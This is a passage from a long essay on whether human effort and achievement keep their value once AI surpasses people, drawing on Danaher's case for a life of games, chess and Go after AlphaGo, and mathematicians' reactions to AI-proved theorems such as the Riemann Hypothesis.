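This is hard to extend from an evening to a lifetime. The friends put aside larger purposes, such as their children and jobs, for two hours and then go back to them, and the game is partly a rest from these. If a person's work, studies and public life were all striving play, she would have fewer lasting purposes to return to. She would still have her family and friends, and she might love carpentry for decades, as people now love the violin. But nearly everyone who now plays happily at something useless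 is also useful in another part of life, so their contentment is weak evidence about people who would not be useful at all.

### Danaher's case for withdrawal

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) gives the fullest argument for building a society around games. Danaher thinks that paid work is bad for most people, even if some enjoy their jobs, and that automation could free them from it. But the same machines would probably also take over science and charitable work. He had earlier proposed that people merge with machines to keep up, but he now recommends that they leave such goals to the machines and withdraw into games, family and friendship.

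Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. He thinks too much would count as a game without this condition. Believers don't regard salvation as trivial, so religion isn't a game in this sense, although the historian Yuval Noah Harari has called it a virtual reality game in which believers score points to get into heaven. A pointless office job isn't a game either, because someone who loses the job may be unable to pay the rent. Danaher stresses that a trivial game can still involve real skills, friendships and pain.

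His main argument concerns craft:

1. The life of a craftsperson is one in which people flourish.
2. Economic and instrumental pressures distort that life, so people can live it best without them.
3. A world of games is free of these pressures and leaves room for craft.
4. So people can best live the life of a craftsperson in a world of games.

To support the first premise, Danaher points to master furniture-makers and chess players, who spend years perfecting a skill and find great satisfaction in using it. He cites the sociologist Richard Sennett, who argues that such people work for love of the craft, not for money or success. He also draws on Alasdair MacIntyre's view that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so that a person can be a courageous soldier or footballer but not courageous in general. MacIntyre thinks almost any activity can provide this context if people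 pursue it seriously, it isn't immoral, and it has some place in a cultural tradition.

Danaher again relies on Sennett for the second premise. Sennett argues that the profit motive pushes craftspeople into mediocre mass production, and that central planning under communism often replaced skill with incompetence. The third premise follows largely from how Danaher defines games. He adds that many crafts are nearly games already. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, and it would be a game if some smiths didn't do it for a living.

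The second premise is the weakest because it treats being paid and being useful as the same kind of pressure. Sennett's examples show that profit and bad planning can damage a craft, but not that usefulness can. A volunteer who builds lifeboats earns nothing, and knowing that a crew will depend on the hull probably makes her more careful. The argument gives a good reason to free craftspeople from the market, but a much weaker one to welcome a world in which nobody needs what they make.

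One of Danaher's two further arguments borrows from Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she ranked labour, which keeps people alive, below work, which builds a lasting human world, and placed action, in which people do new things in the company of others, at the top. She feared that modern life was turning everything into labour. Danaher thinks that games would restore the higher kinds of activity, since players invent new moves before an audience of equals, and that free time would let people take part in politics as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. He puts little weight on this argument because it depends on accepting Arendt's ranking. The political part also requires that people still govern themselves, which they would not do if AI made the significant decisions.

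The other argument defends idleness. Danaher notes that unconditional payments in basic income experiments did not make people idle. Following the philosopher Brian O'Connor, he also argues that idleness wouldn't be so bad anyway, because idle people can live as they choose without having to meet the demands of employers and customers, and they are harder to manipulate because they don't need anything from anyone. This is in tension with the craft argument, since a master furniture-maker isn't idle. It also leaves out that people who no longer need an employer would depend on the machines and on whoever or whatever controls them.

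In his book of the same year, *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher calls his ideal the "virtual utopia". He concedes that withdrawing to virtual worlds looks at first like giving up. Vector's review of *Automation and Utopia* lists what he hopes people would gain, including agency, stability and a choice among many utopias. This last hope comes from Nozick, who thought the best society would let people with different values live in different ways. The virtual utopia need not involve computers. A cricket match on a village green qualifies, provided nothing important depends on the result and the players know it. Because they know this, they are not deceived, unlike Nozick's customer in the tank.

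### Objections to a life of games

The obvious objection is that this life is impoverished, because people would leave the relief of suffering and the search for knowledge to machines and spend their time on things that don't matter. Danaher replies that there are many human goods and no agreed ranking of the lives that combine them. He adds that a society able to play all day must first have ended poverty and disease. He also argues that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars are safer, nobody should insist on driving and put others at risk, and the same could hold for medicine. That seems right, but people can have a duty to give up something valuable, so this argument doesn't show that those who step aside lose nothing.

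Danaher's own theory of meaning strengthens the objection. *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life* (Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, 2023) reports his view that a meaningful life requires both personal fulfilment and some positive difference to the world, chiefly through the good, the true or the beautiful. By that standard, a game with no purpose beyond itself can fulfil its players but does little for the world. Danaher's best answer is probably to appeal to beauty, because he is less sure that machines would keep people from making art than from making discoveries.

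Others worry that people would become selfish. Danaher answers that work keeps many people from their families and friends, and that refusing to contribute is selfish only where others have to make up for it. This is convincing, because when machines feed everybody, someone who plays chess all day takes nothing from their neighbours. Some people would doubtless use games to seek fame, but Danaher expects status to matter less once it no longer brings economic security, and he points to the many amateurs who play every week with no hope of fame.

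Cea and colleagues object from the standpoint of *buen vivir* ("good living"), a Latin American philosophy with indigenous roots that understands a good life as harmony with oneself, society and nature. They first complain that Danaher's virtual utopia is indistinct, since if a cricket match counts as virtual, he has only renamed Suits's utopia. They therefore take him to mean computer-generated worlds and make three arguments against them. Such worlds would add to the environmental damage that automation already causes. They would make friendship depend on equipment that can break down, costs money and exposes private conversations to surveillance. They would also cut people off from nature, which *buen vivir* holds to be valuable in itself and part of what gives human lives meaning.

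A capable and benevolent AI could probably deal with the breakdowns, cost and surveillance, and perhaps much of the pollution. The argument about nature is harder to answer, because a simulated forest is not a forest, however well it works. But all three arguments are about computer simulation, so they don't apply to hiking or village cricket. Cea and colleagues accept this, and say that a utopia of games without virtual worlds may be a good candidate.

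A custom they describe among the Aymara of Bolivia raises a deeper problem for games. A person follows a *thakhi*, or communal path, taking on more responsibility for the community over a lifetime. Someone might start by helping at the school, then keep the minutes at meetings, and later lead a ceremonial dance group or give a banquet for everybody. AI would make some of this service unnecessary, though perhaps not the dance, since the community wants its own members to lead it. The path has a point because other people rely on the person following it. But a player can quit a game whenever she likes, and although her teammates might be annoyed, they would rarely be seriously worse off.

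Voluntary challenges can therefore replace only part of what necessary work provides. They offer as much effort as anyone wants and, if Hurka is right that difficulty is valuable in itself, most of what is good about achievement. But they lack the added value of bringing about something good that would not otherwise have happened, and they give nobody a say in how AI governs. How much a person would lose depends on her current work. A clerk who processes insurance claims may find learning to climb harder than her job ever was, and she gives up little if the claims were easy to automate. A surgeon who takes up operating as a sport could keep all of her skill, but her operations would no longer help patients.

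## Chess and Go after machines surpassed the players

Chess and Go show what happens to people who devoted themselves to a difficult activity when machines become much better at it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer won a match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Machines took nearly twenty years longer to beat the best Go players. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. The game has far more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calling Go AI's "holy grail" since Deep Blue.

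In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Demis Hassabis's company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that more than 200 million people watched. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where the program needed it. Lee won the fourth game with a move that he says he would never have played against a person. According to 김 (2026), in *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어*, he wanted only to trigger a bug, and it was the one time he knowingly played against his own beliefs about Go.

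Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He later gave a second reason, quoted in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026). He said he had learned Go as an art and used to inspire fans by finding new ways to play it, but now players copy their moves from "an answer key".

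The first reason applies to very few people, because almost everyone who has played Go knew of a better player. The second is about contributing something new, and would trouble even a player who had never cared about being champion.

The gap has grown since then. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Before the match he said nobody can currently beat AI in an even game, according to the International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

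### Who still plays

Chess is more popular than ever by most available measures. Chess.com had one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014, according to its *Chess Stats* (2025). It passed 100 million in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*. These are registrations, and many of the accounts must be idle or duplicates. The number of games played is a better sign of activity. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23,035,551 games against each other on the site on 17 February 2026.

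The website's figures begin too late for a comparison with the time before Deep Blue, but the American federation is older. It had close to a record 95,000 members in early 2020, according to US Chess' *FY 2024-25 Promotional Memberships Report* (2025). Membership fell to 52,000 during the pandemic, the lowest level since 1983 (US Chess, 2023). It then passed 100,000 for the first time and was nearly 109,000 in July 2023, according to the federation's annual report (US Chess, 2023). More Americans were paying to belong to the federation a quarter of a century after Kasparov's defeat than at any time before it. The internet probably explains much of the growth in chess, and although these figures don't show that strong computers attracted anyone, they do show that computers didn't drive people away.

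There is less evidence on Go, and it is less encouraging. In an interview in 서울신문's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin Jin-seo said that people describe Korean Go as being in a slump and that many domestic tournaments have disappeared. He didn't blame AI for this, and he hoped his match against KataGo would revive interest.

Spectators still prefer to watch people. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator quoted by Griffin, says games between programs are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Fans want to see mistakes and comebacks.

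### Whether the players improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because people seem to learn mainly early moves from AI.

To measure the quality of a move, the researchers had KataGo choose a move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning after each move, and the researchers subtracted the difference from 100%. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97%. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that created a sequence no earlier game in the database contained, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first did this at move 10 scored 50, and one that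 first did it at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs. Novelty had been slowly declining, because each year's games use up more of the possible sequences, but it jumped when quality did. Before the change, a novel move was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, so experimenting lowered the quality of play much less than before.

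The professionals seem to have learned something they could apply by themselves in new positions, rather than just memorising the computer's moves. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation by removing the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. The rise in novelty also remained when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and treated those games as having come first.

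The study doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement, a limitation noted in the paper. It also used KataGo to rate the moves, so players who trained with similar programs may have scored higher partly because they had learned to play like it. This is a minor concern, since a program that can beat the best human players is probably a good guide to which moves win.

Players and fans complain that openings have become repetitive, even though measured novelty has risen. Many professionals told Griffin that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to AI's suggestions. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, called the endlessly repeated openings "very tiring and painful to watch". The complaints and the rise in novelty can both be accurate because the novelty index measures only how early a game departs from all earlier ones, and two games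 that differ by one stone can still look the same to a spectator.

### What professionals gained and lost

Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players, learned Go from her father, also a professional. She told Griffin that she discovered through AI that the intuition she had built up over the years was wrong, and that she needed time to abandon it. But she also saw that the top men, who had seemed invincible, made mistakes. Women had struggled to get into the male circles where the strongest players trained, but now they can train with a program. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament.

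Players disagree about whether AI has made Go more equal overall. Griffin reports that it narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. Lee thinks the best players use AI best and have pulled further ahead, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

Professionals still play one another, but they also rely on one another less to understand their games. The best way to study used to be to play a professional and go over the game together afterwards. Now a player can use a program at home to check whether a move was good. An official of the Korean Go association said in 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* that group study has gradually faded and that the Sosohoe, a long-established study group, has lost the basis for its activities.

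Shin Jin-seo is happier with the change than Lee. He told the Seoul Shinmun that nobody can copy everything AI does, so the best players have to turn what they memorise into their own style and hide their plans from opponents who have studied the same moves. He also told Griffin that he believes he can play games that tell "a story that only a human can". Lee was in his thirties when AlphaGo beat him, while Shin was a teenager who took up the programs early. This fits the idea that such a loss is worst for people whose ambitions formed before it, though two players are not much evidence.

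### Chess with the machine allowed

In face-to-face tournament chess, players may not consult a computer during a game. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows it in correspondence chess, where players can think about a move for days. Comparing the two is the nearest thing to an experiment on letting players use computers.

Correspondence chess used to produce fewer draws. Jon Edwards won a strong North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. In the world championship final he won in 2022, only one of 120 games had a winner, excluding forfeits and a clerical error, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, adds that strong events now regularly end without a single win. Shuffling the starting position, as Chess 960 does, doesn't necessarily help. A Chess 960 final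 that ran from August 2022 to June 2026 needed an additional tie-break, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

Draws also become more common as people playing without help get better. A quarter of the games in the 1886 world championship match were drawn, compared with more than three quarters of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The trend has gone further in correspondence chess, where almost every game is now a draw.

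Human players still choose openings to suit their opponents, search databases of millions of games and decide which lines to analyse more deeply. As recently as 2017, Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he had found before the game and then checked by computer. People and programs had both overlooked the move because it at first appears to lose a piece.

Since then engines have improved so much that he thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre slowly in positions with locked pawns and exploit advantages too far ahead for the engine to calculate. In the final, he spent 37 moves this way to induce his opponent to push one pawn. He believed he could force the next push too, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. One of the two wins that made him champion came from an opponent's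 clerical error.

Correspondence players still make an effort, and Edwards spent thousands of hours trying in vain to win a single game. But their skill rarely affects the result any more. A player who only entered the engine's choices would be doing the same job as the man who placed AlphaGo's stones. Competitive chess between people therefore seems to depend on keeping engines out of the game itself, even if the players train with them beforehand. Two friends can rely on each other's honesty, since winning with a computer would spoil their evening. When there is prize money, someone has to enforce the ban on computer help. Chess.com uses a monitoring system called Proctor in prize events for titled players.

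### From the board to the rest of life

An essay in Nautilus cites chess as a reason for optimism about what people will do if machines surpass them at everything. A fast car could cover a marathon in about 12 minutes, ten times faster than the record holder, yet nobody thinks this makes the runner's achievement pointless. The authors argue that people care more about craft and meaning than about usefulness, and hope the same will be true of science.

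The comparison works well for activities whose results nobody needs. The essay points out that the marathon was never a means of transport. A weak chess move harms only the player who makes it, so keeping computers out of a tournament does the public no harm. A surgeon could not fairly ask for the same protection if, as Danaher argues, people should step aside where machines are safer.

Chess players also have the company of human opponents, which is a large part of what makes games worth playing. The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reported that Lee compared playing AlphaGo to hitting tennis balls against a wall. People could still play each other in a world run by AI. But this wouldn't make up for losing work whose point was to help somebody, because an opponent needs only a good game.

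Most people who play chess or any other game are useful elsewhere in their lives, so professionals are a better test. Shin Jin-seo says that Go used to be 101% of his life and is now about 99%, and he seems content. But he earns a living from Go and his country relies on him in international matches, so he is still needed in ways a hobbyist in a fully automated world might not be.

After retiring, Lee looked for work in which he would have an edge as a human, and began designing board games, giving talks and teaching at a university. According to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, he discussed the future of Go on stage in March 2026 while an AI system listened, and about twenty minutes later it had built a playable Go program that he judged stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. He still thinks "the human game can continue", because human moves express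 personality and emotion. He may well be right about Go, but a superintelligence would leave no field in which he could have the kind of edge he was looking for.

Players and their federations also decide how much machine use to allow. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. It could ban them, though it would struggle to catch offenders. At its 2023 congress, it considered a new tie-break to make games more competitive. Chess and Go therefore support the claim that people can still find effort and achievement worthwhile after machines surpass them, but they are not examples of people losing control of the activity itself.

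## Mathematics when AI proves the theorems first

A chess federation can ban engines from its tournaments, but mathematicians can't stop a company from using AI to prove theorems. Mathematics also differs from chess in that other people use the results. Once a theorem is proved, everyone can build on it and nobody needs to prove it again. Mathematicians who see a machine solve their favourite problem may lose both a hard task they enjoyed and the chance to add to human knowledge.

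### AI mathematics at the end of 2026

FrontierMath is a set of problems the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

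By then, AI companies were also working on unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that one of the company's models disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May, and adds ten further results. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.

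On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

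One of the October results concerned the Riemann Hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how evenly prime numbers are spread. A formula of Carl Friedrich Gauss's predicts about 78,627 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to *n* never grows much faster than the square root of *n*. OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit, roughly *n* to the power 7/8. For primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, this allows an error of around 10<sup>21</sup>, whereas the full hypothesis allows around 10<sup>12</sup>. Even so, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

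Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalisation. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, but no readable proof. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

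### How much people have checked

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after the announcement. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

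Confidence in the other results varies. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error caused the withdrawals and that OpenAI revised fourteen other papers. It also reports that a company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

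Lean doesn't remove every doubt either. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes result doesn't match the paper it came with, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes this finding and another batch of results from 26 October. OpenAI published two of those but withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it.

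A proof can also pass every check without anyone understanding it. By 29 November one team had compressed the Riemann code to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta, but mathematicians still had to work out the ideas.

### What mathematicians say

Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a holiday in China to find the October manuscripts on his phone. They appeared to settle almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, and he wrote that the rest of the day felt long. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes his response and many others. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two nearly unrelated problems. He concluded that mathematicians should widen their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever still seems distinctively human.

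Nicholas Williams finds it sad, for people who like solving problems, that the ability to solve them no longer sets mathematicians apart. But he adds that mathematicians also have to think of good conjectures, and that the goal must always be human understanding. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, went further in a lecture reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He called problem-solving a means to broader ends and said that pursuing it blindly was now harming mathematics.

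Henry Bradford fears that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute anything to mathematics.

Other complaints are about control. Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He accuses OpenAI of destroying this resource for its own financial interests. More than two dozen Fields medallists published an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Chess federations decide how players may use machines, but in mathematics OpenAI chose which problems to attack and when to publish the answers. Mathematicians have lost this control to companies rather than to the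 AI itself.

Some people are much happier. Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the Riemann Hypothesis, and although he feels the loss of a guiding aim, he was delighted to watch Claude overtake him near the end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has little patience with the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he imagines G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him for all those new identities.

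These views come from people who chose to speak, often within days of the news, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction is. But they show that mathematicians want different things from their work, including hard problems, understanding, a say in the field's direction and the chance to contribute, and that AI threatens some of these more than others.

### Achievement without a valuable product

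The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives an account of achievement on which AI takes away surprisingly little. In *Achievement* (2015), she divides an achievement into a process and a product. The process has to be difficult, which for her means that it takes enough intense effort. The person also has to cause the product competently, which requires some understanding of how her actions bring it about. A student who writes down symbols at random and happens to produce a valid proof hasn't achieved anything, however hard she worked.

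The product needn't be valuable. Climbing a mountain is an achievement even if the climber does nothing useful at the top. Bradford explains the value of such achievements through perfectionism, the view that it is good in itself to exercise characteristic human capacities well. People exercise their will when they make an effort and their reason when they bring something about competently. A valuable product can make an achievement better, but the exercise of these capacities has value whatever the product is worth. (Hurka's defence of difficult games reaches a similar conclusion, but puts more weight on the complexity of the plan.)

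If Bradford is right, a mathematician's achievement doesn't become worthless because a machine proved the theorem first. As long as the mathematician doesn't look up the answer, proving the theorem takes as much will and reason as it would have otherwise.

One objection is that people don't seem to miss difficult work much once a machine can do it. William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician, calculated π to 707 digits by hand, but a mistake at the 527th made the rest wrong. He also spent years on a table of the reciprocals of primes, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could produce the table in a day. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who tells this story in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, feels sad about Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. Bradford could reply that the table was a real achievement, but that such repetitive work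 exercises reason very little and later mathematicians had better uses for their time. This reply is convincing about Shanks, but it would be less comforting if machines also did the work that mathematicians moved on to.

Another objection is that mathematicians often admire ease. They would probably admire a two-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found over lunch more than a thousand-page proof that took a decade. Bradford can reply that they are admiring the proof, or the person's talent, and that the decade of work is still the greater achievement. But then achievement in her sense is only part of what mathematicians value.

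### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm attach more importance to the product, and fear that people will play too small a part in producing valuable results. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), they argue that the size of an achievement depends on four things: how valuable the outcome is, how far the person's own actions rather than luck produced it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily.

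A mathematician who proves a new theorem unaided does well on all four criteria. If an AI has already published a proof, she still acts voluntarily, works hard and reaches the result through her own reasoning. How to count the value of the outcome is less clear, because the theorem is as important as ever but people already knew it. If she found a different route to it, her proof may still teach them something.

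Alpöge is an example of a mathematician who directs an AI. He started from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proves an analogous result in an easier setting. One of Stepanov's steps doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it, while Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. That is a substantial contribution to a very valuable result. But the Hindustan Times reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps and isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He warned that his own description of them "might make zero sense". He knows why the Lean check shows that the theorem is true, but he doesn't fully understand how the argument proves it. On Bradford's account, he competently caused some of the proof, so he has achieved something great, but less than if he had worked it all out himself.

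People who direct an AI can contribute far less than that. Nyholm makes the point by adapting John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces flawless Chinese replies. In Nyholm's version, which Tubali retells, the person passes the messages to a chatbot instead. The replies may be excellent even though the person has no idea what they mean. Someone who gives an AI an open problem and receives a proof an hour later is in much the same position, except that they chose the problem.

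A mathematician who only reads the AI's proof has no part in producing the theorem. But she may spend two years working out why it is true, and her understanding is also an outcome, one that is hard to reach and that she could reach only through her own reasoning. AI has not diminished this achievement if her goal was to understand the primes, and may even have made it possible. Reading the proof would not, however, satisfy a wish to be the person who settled the question.

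Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* (2024), are more pessimistic about the process, as their term "striving gaps" suggests. Someone who spent twelve years on a problem that a machine could solve in an afternoon might understandably find the effort worthless. Bradford's account implies that the twelve years keep their value, because the work exercised the same capacities. But her account depends on people continuing to make the effort, and a student who expects to be overtaken may never begin. Knell and Rüther think people can also find meaning in more passive ways of relating to valuable things, which might include enjoying a beautiful proof.

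Daniel Tigard has criticized the idea of an achievement gap, and Scripter lists Vacek and himself as critics too. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* (2021), Tigard agrees that automation threatens people's achievements but denies that it creates a gap comparable to a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be responsible. One reason to agree with him is that nobody need be owed the credit when a machine proves a theorem, whereas people may demand that somebody answer for a death. But his objection concerns how to describe the loss, and a mathematician who hoped to prove the theorem has still lost the opportunity, whether or not any credit is unclaimed.

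### Whether it matters to be first

Lederman grew up admiring the explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogs. Scott arrived a month later, after his motor sledges had failed and his men had hauled their loads by hand. He was devastated to be there "without the reward of priority". Motors soon ended that kind of exploration, and in 1926 Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship. Lederman fears that AI will do the same to the exploration of ideas. Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen, so if being first is valuable for its own sake, AI could use up a good that people can never replace.

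He eventually decided that it doesn't, because of this argument:

1. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions.
2. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier.
3. We wouldn't think that Fleming's life had gone any worse.
4. So what matters is what a discovery brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding or the cure, and not being first.

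Unlike an AI company, the alien in this example told nobody on Earth. Suppose it had left penicillin and instructions in every hospital in 1900, and Fleming, who hadn't heard, rediscovered penicillin in 1928. His discovery would have saved nobody, and most people would think it mattered much less. Lederman can accept this, since he thinks consequences are what matter. But his argument then offers mathematicians little reassurance, because once an AI publishes its proofs, proving the same theorems later loses most of its consequences.

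One could also reply that penicillin is a poor test, because the lives it saved matter so much that they hide any smaller value in being first. Polar exploration is a better test. Suppose someone found the diary of a forgotten expedition whose members reached the South Pole in 1890 and died on the way back. Amundsen's journey would have been just as hard and had the same effects on the world, yet many people would think he had lost something. Perhaps they would only be thinking of his title in the record books. If not, being first has some value of its own, though the example gives no reason to think the value is large.

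There is now a real case to compare with these. Alessandro Masullo began looking for a proof of a generalised Riemann Hypothesis in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford and worked on it without AI for nearly twelve years. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months. They planned another year of work, but released the 940-page draft within hours of Alpöge announcing his result. Ravi Vakil (2026) made the draft public in a blog post, *Hurried Announcement*, in which he wrote, "I hope people quickly check it".

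The draft is incomplete. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems, and that about eight hours after the release Vakil added that people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. According to the article, Conrad said they rushed the release because he feared that if they kept quiet, people would come to believe that human creativity requires AI.

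If Masullo can repair his proof, it will be just as much of an achievement in Bradford's sense despite coming second, because he worked without Alpöge's proof to follow. He would have lost the chance to be the first to show that the hypothesis is true. But his proof would cover a wider family of functions, and a person could read it. It could be more useful than Alpöge's to mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true.

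Lederman admits that his own argument doesn't console him. His job was to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, and he learned as a child that the prize goes to whoever is first. He thinks later generations may rightly have other values. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mentions that the news didn't surprise his nine-year-old son. He writes that perhaps one has to have grown up when people still did the mathematics to be surprised.

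### Thurston on human understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argues that the main point of mathematicians' work is to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to prove theorems. One of his examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that worked through a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thinks that few of them seriously doubted the result, and that they were unhappy because they wanted to understand why it was true.

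As a young man, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, faster than other mathematicians could follow. Many soon began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He says that plenty of interesting questions remained. But his papers were hard to learn from, and they gave answers when his colleagues wanted to understand the subject and take part in it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought and building tools others could use. He published fewer theorems than he could have, and many other mathematicians joined in.

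OpenAI's October release resembles Thurston's work on foliations in many ways. Wilton found that the papers varied wildly in quality and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. If Thurston is right, companies could reduce the harm by explaining the results better and leaving other people something to do. OpenAI says it will improve the explanations and citations in future, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

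Thurston's view also leaves mathematicians plenty of work after the machine has finished. Aaronson thinks they will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. The Nautilus essay compares superintelligence to an alien that lands on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. Learning what it knows might take generations. Early Western scientists believed that God already had the answers, and this didn't discourage them.

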